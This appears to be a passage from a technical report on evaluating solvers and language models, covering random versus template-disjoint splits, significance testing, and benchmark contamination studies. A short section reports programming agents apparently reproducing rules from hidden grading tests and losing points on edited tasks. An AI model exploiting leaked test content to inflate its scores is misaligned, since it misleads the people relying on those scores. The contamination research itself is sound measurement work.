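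MATH-Perturb seems to have no published scores for models released in 2026, so its results describe an earlier generation. A rerun would need a better control for difficulty, such as problems that require the same new method but do not resemble any well-known problem. If a model solved these control problems more often than the edited problems, the resemblance to the original must have misled it.

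## How to compare a low-overlap score with a random-split score

Solvers usually score lower on low-overlap data than on a random split. Before attributing the difference to overlap, researchers need to rule out a smaller training set, chance, harder items and a test set with too few templates. Even then, they have to decide which score better predicts how the solver will do in use. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they have different kinds of new data in mind.

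### Matching the sizes

A template-disjoint split seldom gives round numbers because some templates cover many more problems than others. If one such split of 508 problems has 378 for training and 130 for testing, the random splits it is compared with should have the same sizes. If the low-overlap method also deletes training items that resemble test items, the same number must be removed from each random training set.

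Some datasets cannot be given a low-overlap split with the same ratio of training to test data as a random split. Liu and Prud'hommeaux (2022), in *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation*, studied dividing words into their meaningful parts, such as "model" and "ing" in "modeling". They tried to put the words with the most parts in the test set while keeping the 3:2 ratio of training to test words from their random splits. For most datasets, no cutoff on the number of parts gave that ratio. In Finnish, a cutoff gave it for at most 11 of 50 samples. Most words have only a few parts, so changing the cutoff by one can move a large share of the words between the training and test sets.

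### Many random splits instead of one

The MAWPS experiments compared each low-overlap half with a single random half, which gives no idea of how much random halves differ from one another. With many random splits of the same size, one can see where the low-overlap score falls among them. These scores form a null distribution, the range of results to expect if the way of splitting made no difference. The p-value is

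p = (c + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of random splits and c is the number that scored as low as the low-overlap split or lower. If a solver gets 61% on the low-overlap split and more than that on all of 99 random splits, p is 1/100. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the low-overlap split as one of the possible splits, so p can never be zero. It also sets a minimum. With 19 random splits, p cannot fall below 0.05.

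The formula comes from *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* by Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026). They trained small language models and tested whether the models preferred "Paula references Robert" to "Paula reference Robert". They split the test pairs into those whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text and those whose key phrase did not. For five of six grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy on the first group 100 to 900 training steps earlier than on the second. To check whether any two groups of those sizes would show such a lag, they randomly reassigned the pairs 1,000 times. The lag was significant in at least two of the three training runs for each of the five patterns, and was zero in all three runs for the sixth.

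They could run 1,000 reassignments because they only had to regroup answers the models had already given. Each new split into training and test data requires retraining the solver, so a researcher may be able to run only 19 or 99 random splits.

A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a score difference, but word frequency could still explain it. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, while random groups have similar mixes of common and rare words. Scores on template-disjoint splits also vary more than scores on random ones, because whole templates move from one side to the other. The score on a single template-disjoint split could be lower than the scores on all 99 random splits just because a few hard templates landed in its test set.

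Cross-validation that keeps all problems from the same template in one fold tests every problem exactly once, as ordinary cross-validation does. The two average scores therefore cover the same problems, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap between them. Repeating both procedures with new folds shows how much each average varies.

### Matching difficulty and solution length

A low-overlap subset or a single low-overlap test set contains different items from its random counterpart, so the two sets have to be matched for difficulty. Length is the easiest part of difficulty to measure, and it can have a large effect by itself.

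Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, put roughly the longest tenth of sentences in the test set and trained on the shorter ones. They report most scores as error reductions:

Error reduction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Error reduction is the share of the errors made by guessing that a system eliminates. If guessing gets 50% right and the system gets 90%, the error reduction is 0.8. For a classifier that uses the language model BERT to identify a word in a sentence, error reduction fell from 0.527 on random splits to 0.232 on the length-based split. Testing instead on all sentences of randomly chosen lengths gave 0.554, so the drop came from testing on sentences longer than any in training.

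Longer texts can also be easier. The same kind of split raised the error reduction from 0.125 to 0.196 in emoji prediction and from 0.681 to 0.720 in news headline classification. Differences in length can therefore hide an effect of overlap or be mistaken for one.

One can match solution length by drawing, for each problem in the low-overlap test set, a random problem with the same number of operations. Overall difficulty is harder to match, but one can estimate it from the success rate of people or of a model that never trained on the dataset.

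Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, recommend matching items by length over correcting for length with a statistical model. They asked eight language models to summarize sentences in one to five emojis and had three Bangla speakers rate the results. The number of emojis explained 78.7% of the differences between the models' average ratings. When the models were ranked using only the 2,599 comparisons in which two models used the same number of emojis, the ranking was almost unrelated to the original (correlation 0.12). A correction would have been unreliable because each model had its own typical number of emojis. The same problem arises if nearly all problems with new templates are long and nearly all familiar ones are short. There will then be few matched pairs, and no correction can make up for the shortage.

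Qiu shows why difficulty should be controlled for before interpreting the effect of grouping. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, has 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. Scores varied almost three times as much when each test set came from 12 of these combinations as when the mix of combinations was fixed. The formula for related problems predicted this increase well, although the problems in a combination shared only subject and difficulty, not a common source.

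### Counting templates instead of items

Qiu also measured how problems that share a template affect confidence intervals. A 95% interval should contain a model's score on the whole pool of problems in 95% of samples. The table shows how often it did when Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic:

| Templates | Problems per template | Interval that treats problems as unrelated | Interval from resampling templates |
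|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide however few templates there were.

Resampling means repeatedly drawing whole templates at random, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. If both kinds of cross-validation cover the same templates, one can recalculate both scores for each draw and use the middle 95% of their differences as an interval for the gap.

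Resampling works poorly with very few groups. For programming tasks from only two software projects, Qiu's resampled intervals contained the right score 53% of the time, and for tasks from one project they never did. Estimating the similarity within groups from other data worked better. Qiu measured this similarity on 15 separate GSM8K questions and used it to widen the ordinary intervals, which then contained the right score in 93% to 98% of samples with 50, 20 or 10 templates. For scores that allow 16 attempts per problem, even these widened intervals contained the right score in only 76% of samples with 10 templates.

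### Reporting both scores

The gap between the two scores is hard to interpret without the scores themselves. A 10-point drop triples the number of errors for a solver that starts at 95%, but increases it by only a sixth for one that starts at 40%. A useful report therefore gives both scores, the gap with its interval, the sizes of the training and test sets, and the number of templates in each.

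*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends at least three test sets for software that reads documents such as invoices. One contains new documents in familiar layouts, another contains layouts or institutions absent from training, and the third comes from a later period or from different scanning conditions. Near-duplicate scans and synthetic copies must stay on one side of the split in all three.

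### The case for repeated random splits

The dispute over which score to trust began with a criticism of fixed splits. Many language datasets come with a standard split, which everyone uses so that their results are comparable. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) argued that researchers may gradually fit their systems to the quirks of one test set.

Gorman and Bedrick retrained six part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on, on 20 random splits of news text from the Penn Treebank. On the standard split, the Stanford tagger was significantly more accurate than the LAPOS tagger, at 97.35% to 97.22%. On the random splits, it was significantly more accurate than LAPOS only once, and it was less accurate twice. On OntoNotes, a relabeled version of much of the same text, its lead was never significant, and it was less accurate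 on 14 of the 20 splits. Most of the other rankings held. They concluded that researchers should test a claimed improvement on many random splits, with a stricter threshold for significance to allow for the number of tests. Szymański and Gorman (2020) later proposed using cross-validation on several datasets to estimate the probability that one system beats another.

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give a newer argument for repetition. If one random split produces scores with variance σ², and the scores from two splits of the same data have covariance τ, the average over K splits has variance

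σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

Using more splits shrinks the first term, but the second approaches τ because all the splits reuse one dataset. In tests on medical images and customer reviews, using 20 splits reduced the noise from a small test set as much as making the test set up to about 11 times larger would have.

This calculation assumes that all items, including future ones, are independent draws from the same source. Repeating the random split makes the estimate more precise but does not change what it estimates. If a solver would average 80% over random splits and 60% on new templates, running 200 random splits will only give a more precise estimate of the 80%.

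Gorman and Bedrick noticed a sign of this when the taggers scored slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training document and once in the test set. A random split of sentences would probably put sentences from that document in both the training and test sets.

### Maximum-distance splits and new text

Søgaard and colleagues replied that random splits give overly optimistic scores. They compared random splits with the length-based split and with a split they call adversarial, which makes the training and test data as different as possible. They measured this difference by Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of earth.

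Finding the most distant split is too slow for datasets of realistic size, so their program approximates it. It picks a random item as the center of the test set, uses the k items closest to it as the test set, and leaves everything else available for training. The program repeats this with new centers, and the researchers average the results over five runs.

The method removes one region of the data from training, but an item just outside that region stays in the training data and can be almost identical to a test item just inside it. The method also doesn't account for templates, so a maximum-distance split of word problems could still have the same equations in the training and test sets.

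Søgaard and colleagues checked all three splits against new text of a similar kind, such as articles from another news agency, other books, or tweets from the day after the training data ended. The table shows error reductions, except that tagging scores are accuracies, headline scores are improvements over copying the input, and translation quality scores are average prediction errors, for which lower is better.

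| Task | Random | Length-based | Maximum-distance | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting translation quality | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
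| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new text for all seven tasks, length-based splits for five and maximum-distance splits for four. The mean squared difference from the result on new text was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length-based ones and 0.011 for maximum-distance ones.

These averages depend heavily on two tasks, identifying words and detecting swapped words, which account for 88% of the squared error of random splits. On the other five tasks, the mean squared difference is about 0.005 for random splits, 0.009 for length-based splits and 0.004 for maximum-distance splits. The consistent overestimates from random splits are therefore stronger evidence than the size of the average error.

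Random splits also gave a higher score to the tagger that did worse on new text. Søgaard and colleagues removed a tagger's CRF layer, which chooses the tags of a sentence together instead of one at a time. Removing it lowered accuracy on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but significantly raised accuracy on new text, from 0.927 to 0.930. They do not report this comparison for maximum-distance splits, so the example is evidence against random splits but doesn't show that maximum-distance splits would have picked the better tagger.

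Some of the gap between scores on old and new text comes from changes over time, which no split of old data can fully capture. On news from 2004, a headline-writing model trained on news from 1994 to 1998 beat simple copying by about half as much as one trained on news from 1999 to 2003. One change was that newspapers increasingly wrote "US" instead of "U.S." Søgaard and colleagues prefer several independently collected test sets to any split, and recommend biased splits only when new data are unavailable.

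### Random and distant splits for dividing words

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, varied how they chose the new data as well as how they split the rest. Their models divided words into parts in 19 languages. For each language, they set aside 10% to 50% of the words as new data, chosen either at random or by maximum distance, and then split the remaining words in one of the same two ways. The table shows average F1 scores for the best of their four models. F1 combines the share of predicted parts that are correct with the share of correct parts that the model finds.

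| How they chose the new words | How they split the rest | Score on the split | Score on the new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| at random | random | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| at random | maximum-distance | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| by maximum distance | random | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| by maximum distance | maximum-distance | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Random splits predicted the score exactly when the new words resembled the old ones, while distant splits underestimated it. When the new words were different, both overestimated the score, but distant splits came closer. Across all four models, distant splits were off by 0.09 on average and random splits by 0.15.

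Models trained on a random split did better on new words than models trained on a maximum-distance split, scoring 0.65 versus 0.59 in the harder case. A maximum-distance split withholds one whole region of the data, so the model learns from less varied words. This doesn't justify using random splits for the estimate, because a developer can retrain on all the data before release.

Random splits predicted the order of the four models slightly more often than distant splits did. When the new words were chosen at random, their order matched the order on the split in 91.5% of cases for random splits and 90.3% for distant splits. For distant new words, the figures were 78.7% and 75.8%. Liu and Dorr take this as support for random splits, but the differences are small, and their best model led the next by at least 0.12 on average, which makes first place easy to predict. Their new words also came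 from the same lists as the old ones, whereas most of Søgaard and colleagues' new text came from other sources or later dates.

With little data, the best model can change from one random sample to another. Liu and Prud'hommeaux drew 50 samples of 2,000 Russian words, and the model that did best on the first sample was best on only 12% of the samples. Across 11 languages, one of the strongest influences on the score was the share of word parts in the test set that also occurred in training. Random splits of a small dataset can differ in overlap by chance, so it helps to publish each split's measured overlap beside its score.

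### Does the choice of split change the ranking?

Random splits would still be good enough for choosing between solvers if overlap inflated all their scores equally. Sadab and Sakhawat tested this with their emoji data. A classifier predicted the emotion of a Bangla sentence from the emojis a language model had chosen for it. The dataset had 4,206 sentences, each with emojis from eight models, for a total of 33,648 rows. When these rows were split randomly, almost every test sentence also appeared in training with another model's emojis.

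Keeping all rows for a sentence on the same side of the split lowered the average F1 from 0.630 to 0.598, so the random split had inflated it by 3.1 points. The eight models' rankings under the two splits correlated at 0.76, and Gemma-3-27B replaced Mistral-Large as the top model.

The change in the top-ranked model is weaker evidence than the score inflation. When Sadab and Sakhawat evaluated each model's emojis separately, the best three models scored within 0.004 of each other, so a small disturbance could change which one ranked first. They also do not report the correlation between rankings from two different random splits. If it were 0.8, most of the reordering would be due to chance.

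Studies in other fields have found similar disagreements. For two datasets of tables with related rows, *Beyond IID* (2026) reports rank correlations of only 0.49 and 0.60 between suitable splits and random ones, though it presents these datasets as examples and they may not be typical. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared 96 versions of a system in cross-validation and on an official test set. The correlation was 0.70, but the best version in cross-validation came 20th on the official test, and only one version was in the top five on both. The official test set was so small that when the researchers resampled its participants, the winner stayed first in only 32% of resamples.

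Researchers can also build a null distribution for rankings by calculating the rank correlation between pairs of random splits. They can then check whether the correlation between random and low-overlap splits is clearly lower.

### Choosing by what users will ask

According to *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the field, the purpose of an evaluation should determine the split, and no single choice is right for all of them. For a solver in regular use, much depends on how often people repeat themselves. If a share f of future requests have a template from the training data, then

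Expected score = f × (score on familiar templates) + (1 − f) × (score on new templates)

On Advising, the university course questions, the copying solver scored 70% with familiar queries and 0% with new ones, so f can matter a lot. If 95% of students' questions fit known queries, it should answer about 67% correctly, close to the random-split score. If only half do, it should answer 35% correctly.

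Random splits are the better guide for a service like a course catalog, where many people want the same few facts. A low-overlap score would make a system that answers two in three of their questions look useless. Low-overlap splits are the better guide for a database assistant whose users mostly combine conditions in new ways, for a classifier that only receives purchases nobody has coded yet, and for claims about ability. If a developer says that a solver can build equations it has never seen, test problems with familiar equations are no evidence for that, even if those equations are common in schoolbooks.

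Developers of an existing service can estimate f by comparing a sample of recent requests with the training templates. For a new service they can only guess f, but they can test the solver on a modest number of new problems to see which score better predicts its accuracy. With 200 unrelated problems, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 3.5 points, which is small enough to tell whether a solver that scored 80% on random splits and 60% on new templates will perform closer to 80% or 60%.

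## Overlap when the model was trained on web-scale data

A low-overlap split works because the researcher who builds it also chooses the solver's training data. This is rarely true for a large language model, because its developers pre-trained it on much of the public web, which may include both the training and test halves of a published benchmark. A researcher can keep every (a+b)-c problem out of the fine-tuning data, but the pre-training text may still contain thousands of them.

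Contamination means that test items are in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct check for it on four base models, which have been pre-trained but have had little or no later training to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. In one case it reproduced the misspelling "examble". It wrote out 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 80% of the questions in GSM8K, compared with 9% and 1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

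Marking all these items wrong lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moves it from first to last of the four. This correction probably overstates the effect of contamination, because the model could have solved some of the items anyway. On GSM8K, the model did not write out 19.9% of the questions, and its corrected score of 17.2% comes entirely from these. It therefore solved about 86% of them, compared with 92% of the questions it did write out. The true effect could be larger than this 6-point gap, because the questions it did not write out may also have been in the training data. Dividing GSM8K differently would not help, because the model can write out most of the questions on both sides of almost any split.

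### Matching runs of words

Developers try to prevent contamination with n-gram matching, where an n-gram is a run of n words. For example, a program lists the 13-word runs in the test items and deletes any training document that contains one. OpenAI used 13-word runs for GPT-3 and 50-character runs for GPT-4. Because these runs are long, light rewording is enough to avoid a match.

Two versions of a programming problem can share very little wording or code. One item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The reference solution keeps a stack of lists left to process. A function in the training data of the open model Olmo 3 does the same job by calling itself on each inner list, and its description and variable names are different. A model that has learned to write one can solve the other, but an n-gram filter would not match them. The training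 function is a semantic duplicate of the test item, like the reworded questions that Lewis and colleagues had people look for in question answering datasets.

### Semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 data

The example comes from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026). They could search Olmo 3's training data for duplicates because its developers publish it. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Semantic duplicates therefore include reworded test items as well as items that pose a more general task or supply the key insight.

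Spiesberger and colleagues computed embeddings for about 260 gigabytes of text, consisting of a 1% random sample of the pre-training data and all the data from later training stages. For each problem in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, they looked at the most similar 0.1% of the training items. They used Gemini 3 Flash to classify up to 100 of these matches per problem in each of five training datasets, and Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the pairs it flagged as duplicates. They also labeled 190 pairs by hand to check Gemini 3 Flash. It recognized at least 96% of the identical or equivalent pairs but missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task was only part of the other. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

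Every MBPP problem and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false positives could also inflate the figures, because each problem has many candidate pairs. With 100 pairs per problem, an error rate of just 1.4% would give 76% of the problems a false duplicate even if no real ones existed. The CodeForces figure depends heavily on how many errors the second model removed. A safer figure is 28%, the share of CodeForces problems whose closest match was a duplicate. The MBPP result is less doubtful because about 40% of the sampled pairs were duplicates.

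The search found no duplicates of MuSR, a benchmark of long stories, such as murder mysteries, that take several steps of reasoning to solve. However, the data for one of Olmo 3's later training stages contained exact copies of about half the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The developers have since corrected this error.

Spiesberger and colleagues then applied published filters to the semantic duplicates they had found:

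| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-word match (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, so the remaining duplicates may be ones that such filters tend to miss. The percentages could be higher on unfiltered web text. Reworded problems may still remain after a developer removes all 13-word matches.

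### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues randomly split each benchmark in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen items) and tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step solutions for training. Each benchmark also had a control from a related area: detective stories for MuSR, science questions for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval's programming problems for MBPP. A general improvement in reasoning or programming should raise the control score too.

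The table shows accuracy after training on exact duplicates, semantic duplicates that the researchers generated, and the most similar non-duplicates in Olmo 3's data. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, the semantic-duplicate results are for the most successful kind of generated duplicate.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | nothing | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
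| MuSR | exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MuSR | similar items | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| ZebraLogic | nothing | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | semantic duplicates | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic | similar items | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP | nothing | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
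| MBPP | exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP | similar items | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

On MuSR, both kinds of duplicate raised accuracy by more than 20 points, and by the same amount on both halves. Someone who sorted the test set by overlap with the training data would therefore see equal scores on items with and without a duplicate, and might wrongly conclude that overlap had no effect.

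Spiesberger and colleagues call such a gain shallow generalization if it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They acknowledge that their controls are too weak to rule out gains on related benchmarks. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective stories, where guessing gives about 24%, so the stories may have been too hard for an improvement to show. The science questions, another control, have little to do with logic puzzles. Of the three controls, HumanEval is the closest to its benchmark, MBPP. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, which looks like a gain in programming skill that is not limited to one benchmark.

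Training on merely similar items barely changed accuracy on MuSR and MBPP and lowered it on ZebraLogic. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the gains come from duplication, not similarity of topic. However, the model also gained more than 20 points on the unseen half of MuSR, whose items had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data, only other problems of the same design. The items from Olmo 3's data may have failed to help because they were not similar enough, as even the closest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to a MuSR item (1 would mean identical embeddings). Some of the gain on MuSR probably also came from imitating Claude's way of working through such stories, since solutions from a better teacher raised the scores further.

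A second experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. About 40% of the 0.1% of training items closest to a given MBPP problem were duplicates of it, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a natural rate of 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 items was 10 to 11 points higher than after training on ordinary examples alone, for Olmo 3 and for two Qwen models. Olmo 3 showed no difference after five passes, and part of its later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

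The rate is realistic for short Python exercises, which are common on the web, but not for MuSR, which had no duplicates in Olmo 3's data. The 500 duplicates also made up 5% of the training examples. In real data, one simple function can duplicate several test items, so duplicates would probably make up a smaller share.

### When exposure does not explain a score

Finding a benchmark's text in the training data does not prove that memorization produced the score. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested models on natural language inference, the task of judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, and found that models often still answer correctly with all the nouns deleted. On MNLI, an older and widely copied benchmark, models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of their performance above chance. They kept 14% to 29% on ANLI, for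 which people wrote hypotheses that fooled strong models.

If memorization explained this, the deletions should reduce performance less on items whose text appears in the training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an open pre-training collection for matching 13-word runs and found matches for the premises of 21% of MNLI items and more than 70% of items in the first two rounds of ANLI. Only 7 of their 80 comparisons between items with and without a match showed a reliable difference, some in each direction. About 4 would be expected by chance.

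Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also had two language models write new items about Wikipedia text from after September 1, 2026. Volunteers checked the answers, leaving 368 items. Some imitated MNLI's style, while others avoided its known false cues, such as "not" in hypotheses that contradict the premise. When the nouns were removed, all eight models tested kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on those without the cues (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removed the small words that carry the cues, all seven models tested this way kept more of their performance on the items without the cues. No model could have memorized these items, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the pattern to spurious associations.

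Like n-gram matching in general, their search would have missed a paraphrased copy of MNLI. Most of the matches were premises from public sources, which don't include the correct answers. Too few hypotheses matched for a useful comparison. The new items are stronger evidence, although a single volunteer checked most of them.

The study is consistent with the Olmo 3 experiments. Training on half of MuSR improved performance on the other half, and familiarity with MNLI's style helps with new items in that style. In both cases a model can benefit from a benchmark's recurring patterns without having been trained on the test item or a paraphrase of it, and searching for duplicates of individual items does not detect this.

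### Newly written tests

GSM-Symbolic and MATH-Perturb make memorized answers less useful by editing existing problems. A more expensive option is to write a new test that matches the old one in style and difficulty, as Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from a language model, and the researchers kept it private at first.

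The researchers who built GSM1k took unusual care to match its difficulty to that of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write one that needed a given number of steps. The researchers then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two models older than GSM8K also did about equally well on the two sets, but they were so weak at math that a difference would have been hard to see.

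Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, including several from the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading models of 2024 lost little or nothing. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One math model had a large drop although it assigned the text no higher a probability than other models did. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability, and their open training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet they had almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also fit a model to a benchmark indirectly, by collecting training data similar to the benchmark or by choosing the model version that scores best on it.

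GSM1k's problems are new, but their solution templates may not be, because its writers followed GSM8K's range of steps and operations. It therefore tests whether a model depends on the published questions, but a model that reuses familiar equation forms can still do well.

More recently, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results for programming agents on 89 tasks before and after changes to the tasks' requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The edited tasks may be harder, and there was no control model that had not been exposed to the originals. On another benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden grading tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. A language model identified these cases, and some of the rules may have been good guesses, but the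 increase is hard to explain by guessing alone.

### Tests dated after training

Contests and exams supply new problems every year, so evaluators can use those that appeared after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) labels programming problems by release date. GPT-4o did worse on problems released after its cutoff, and an early DeepSeek model did worse on problems from around its release. The drop occurred mainly on problems from one website, LeetCode, while scores on problems from other websites stayed fairly smooth, which a general rise in difficulty would not explain.

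In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high school contest, using human contestants' scores to adjust for difficulty. Many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 problems than expected from their 2025 results. But problems in a new contest are not always new. A web search found 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems already online in a similar form.

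Contamination cannot account for the best recent results. GPT-5.5 has a documented training cutoff of December 2025. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), it scored 97% on AIME 2026 and on another high school contest from February 2026, and 98% on the proofs of the USA Math Olympiad that March. The best model available before the 2025 olympiad scored less than 5% on that contest's problems. The recent scores leave almost no room for a drop on unfamiliar problems, so the 2026 contests can no longer measure how much a leading model relies on familiar ones.

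Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that comparing scores before and after a model's training cutoff, a common check for weaker models or harder tests, can mislead. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known only after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Training data covers the world just before the cutoff better than the world a year later, and this legitimate advantage on earlier questions produces the same pattern of scores as contamination.

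Their remedy is to look for a sudden jump exactly at the cutoff and subtract any jump in a control model with a different cutoff:

Jump = (A − C just before the cutoff) − (A − C just after it)

Here A is the score of the model under study and C is the control's score on the same questions. Knowledge should fade gradually, while contamination should stop at the training cutoff, so a jump there suggests contamination. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o had a jump of 9.0 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 9.5 points, each at its own cutoff, with no significant jump at other dates. On forecasting questions, four leading models had no significant jump in this comparison, but GPT-5.5 did have one when Zhang and Stadie compared it with archived forecasts by earlier GPT models. Their tests could easily miss small amounts of contamination.

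Whether scores drop after a model's training cutoff also depends on how the questions are worded. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored about 2 points higher on questions from papers that came out after their cutoffs. When the researchers instead blanked out words in the papers' summaries, most scores dropped after the cutoff. Rewriting the LiveCodeBench problems also removed the clear drop on that benchmark, although the same solutions still worked.

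They then took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier open model, and estimated which documents most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 78% of the fill-in questions but only 18% of the rewritten ones. A flat score over time can therefore mean that the model cannot use what it memorized, even though the source was in its training data.

This limits what we can conclude from several 2026 checks that found no drop. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on items from after their cutoffs as on earlier ones, but GPT-5.4 had only three such items. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports no consistent decline on newer exams, and *InteractBench* (2026) reports no sharp drop by release year in competitive programming. But *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) reports that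 Gemini 3 Pro did better on Linux kernel bugs that developers had fixed before its cutoff. Its patches for those bugs were also more often nearly the same as the developers' own, which is a more specific sign of memory than a higher success rate.

### Where controlled splits still work

A researcher who fine-tunes a model still controls the fine-tuning data. Two copies of the same pre-trained model, one fine-tuned on a random split and the other on a template-disjoint split of the same size, have seen the same web data. If the test items are equally hard, a difference in their scores comes from the fine-tuning data. Spiesberger and colleagues relied on this when they used Qwen models, whose pre-training data are secret. The comparison can still understate reliance on overlap, because the models may already have seen the withheld templates during pre-training.

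When the training data is open, researchers can extend the split to pre-training. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched 630 million rows of text for 13-word runs from the test items, removed the 0.13% of rows with a match, and retrained a model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. This rules out exact copies as the explanation for its results, but paraphrases could remain. An embedding search like the one for Olmo 3 would catch more of them. Retraining a leading model this way would be far too expensive for most researchers.

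Developers can also add overlap on purpose. Zhang and Stadie reanalyzed published results from pairs of models that differed only in whether their pre-training data contained benchmark items. One copy of an item raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that the advantage from early contamination faded during further pre-training. It reappeared on math and programming problems after the models learned to follow instructions, so testing only the base model could have missed it.

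The easiest way to make a controlled split is to vary the solved examples that evaluators often put before each question in the prompt. They can choose examples that share the question's template or examples that don't. Because the model stays the same, they can ask it every question both ways, so differences in question difficulty cannot affect the comparison. The two sets of examples should match in number and length.

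Such a test measures only how much the model relies on the examples in its prompt. A model that solves an (a+b)-c problem equally well after unrelated examples may be working out the equation by reasoning or recalling it from pre-training.
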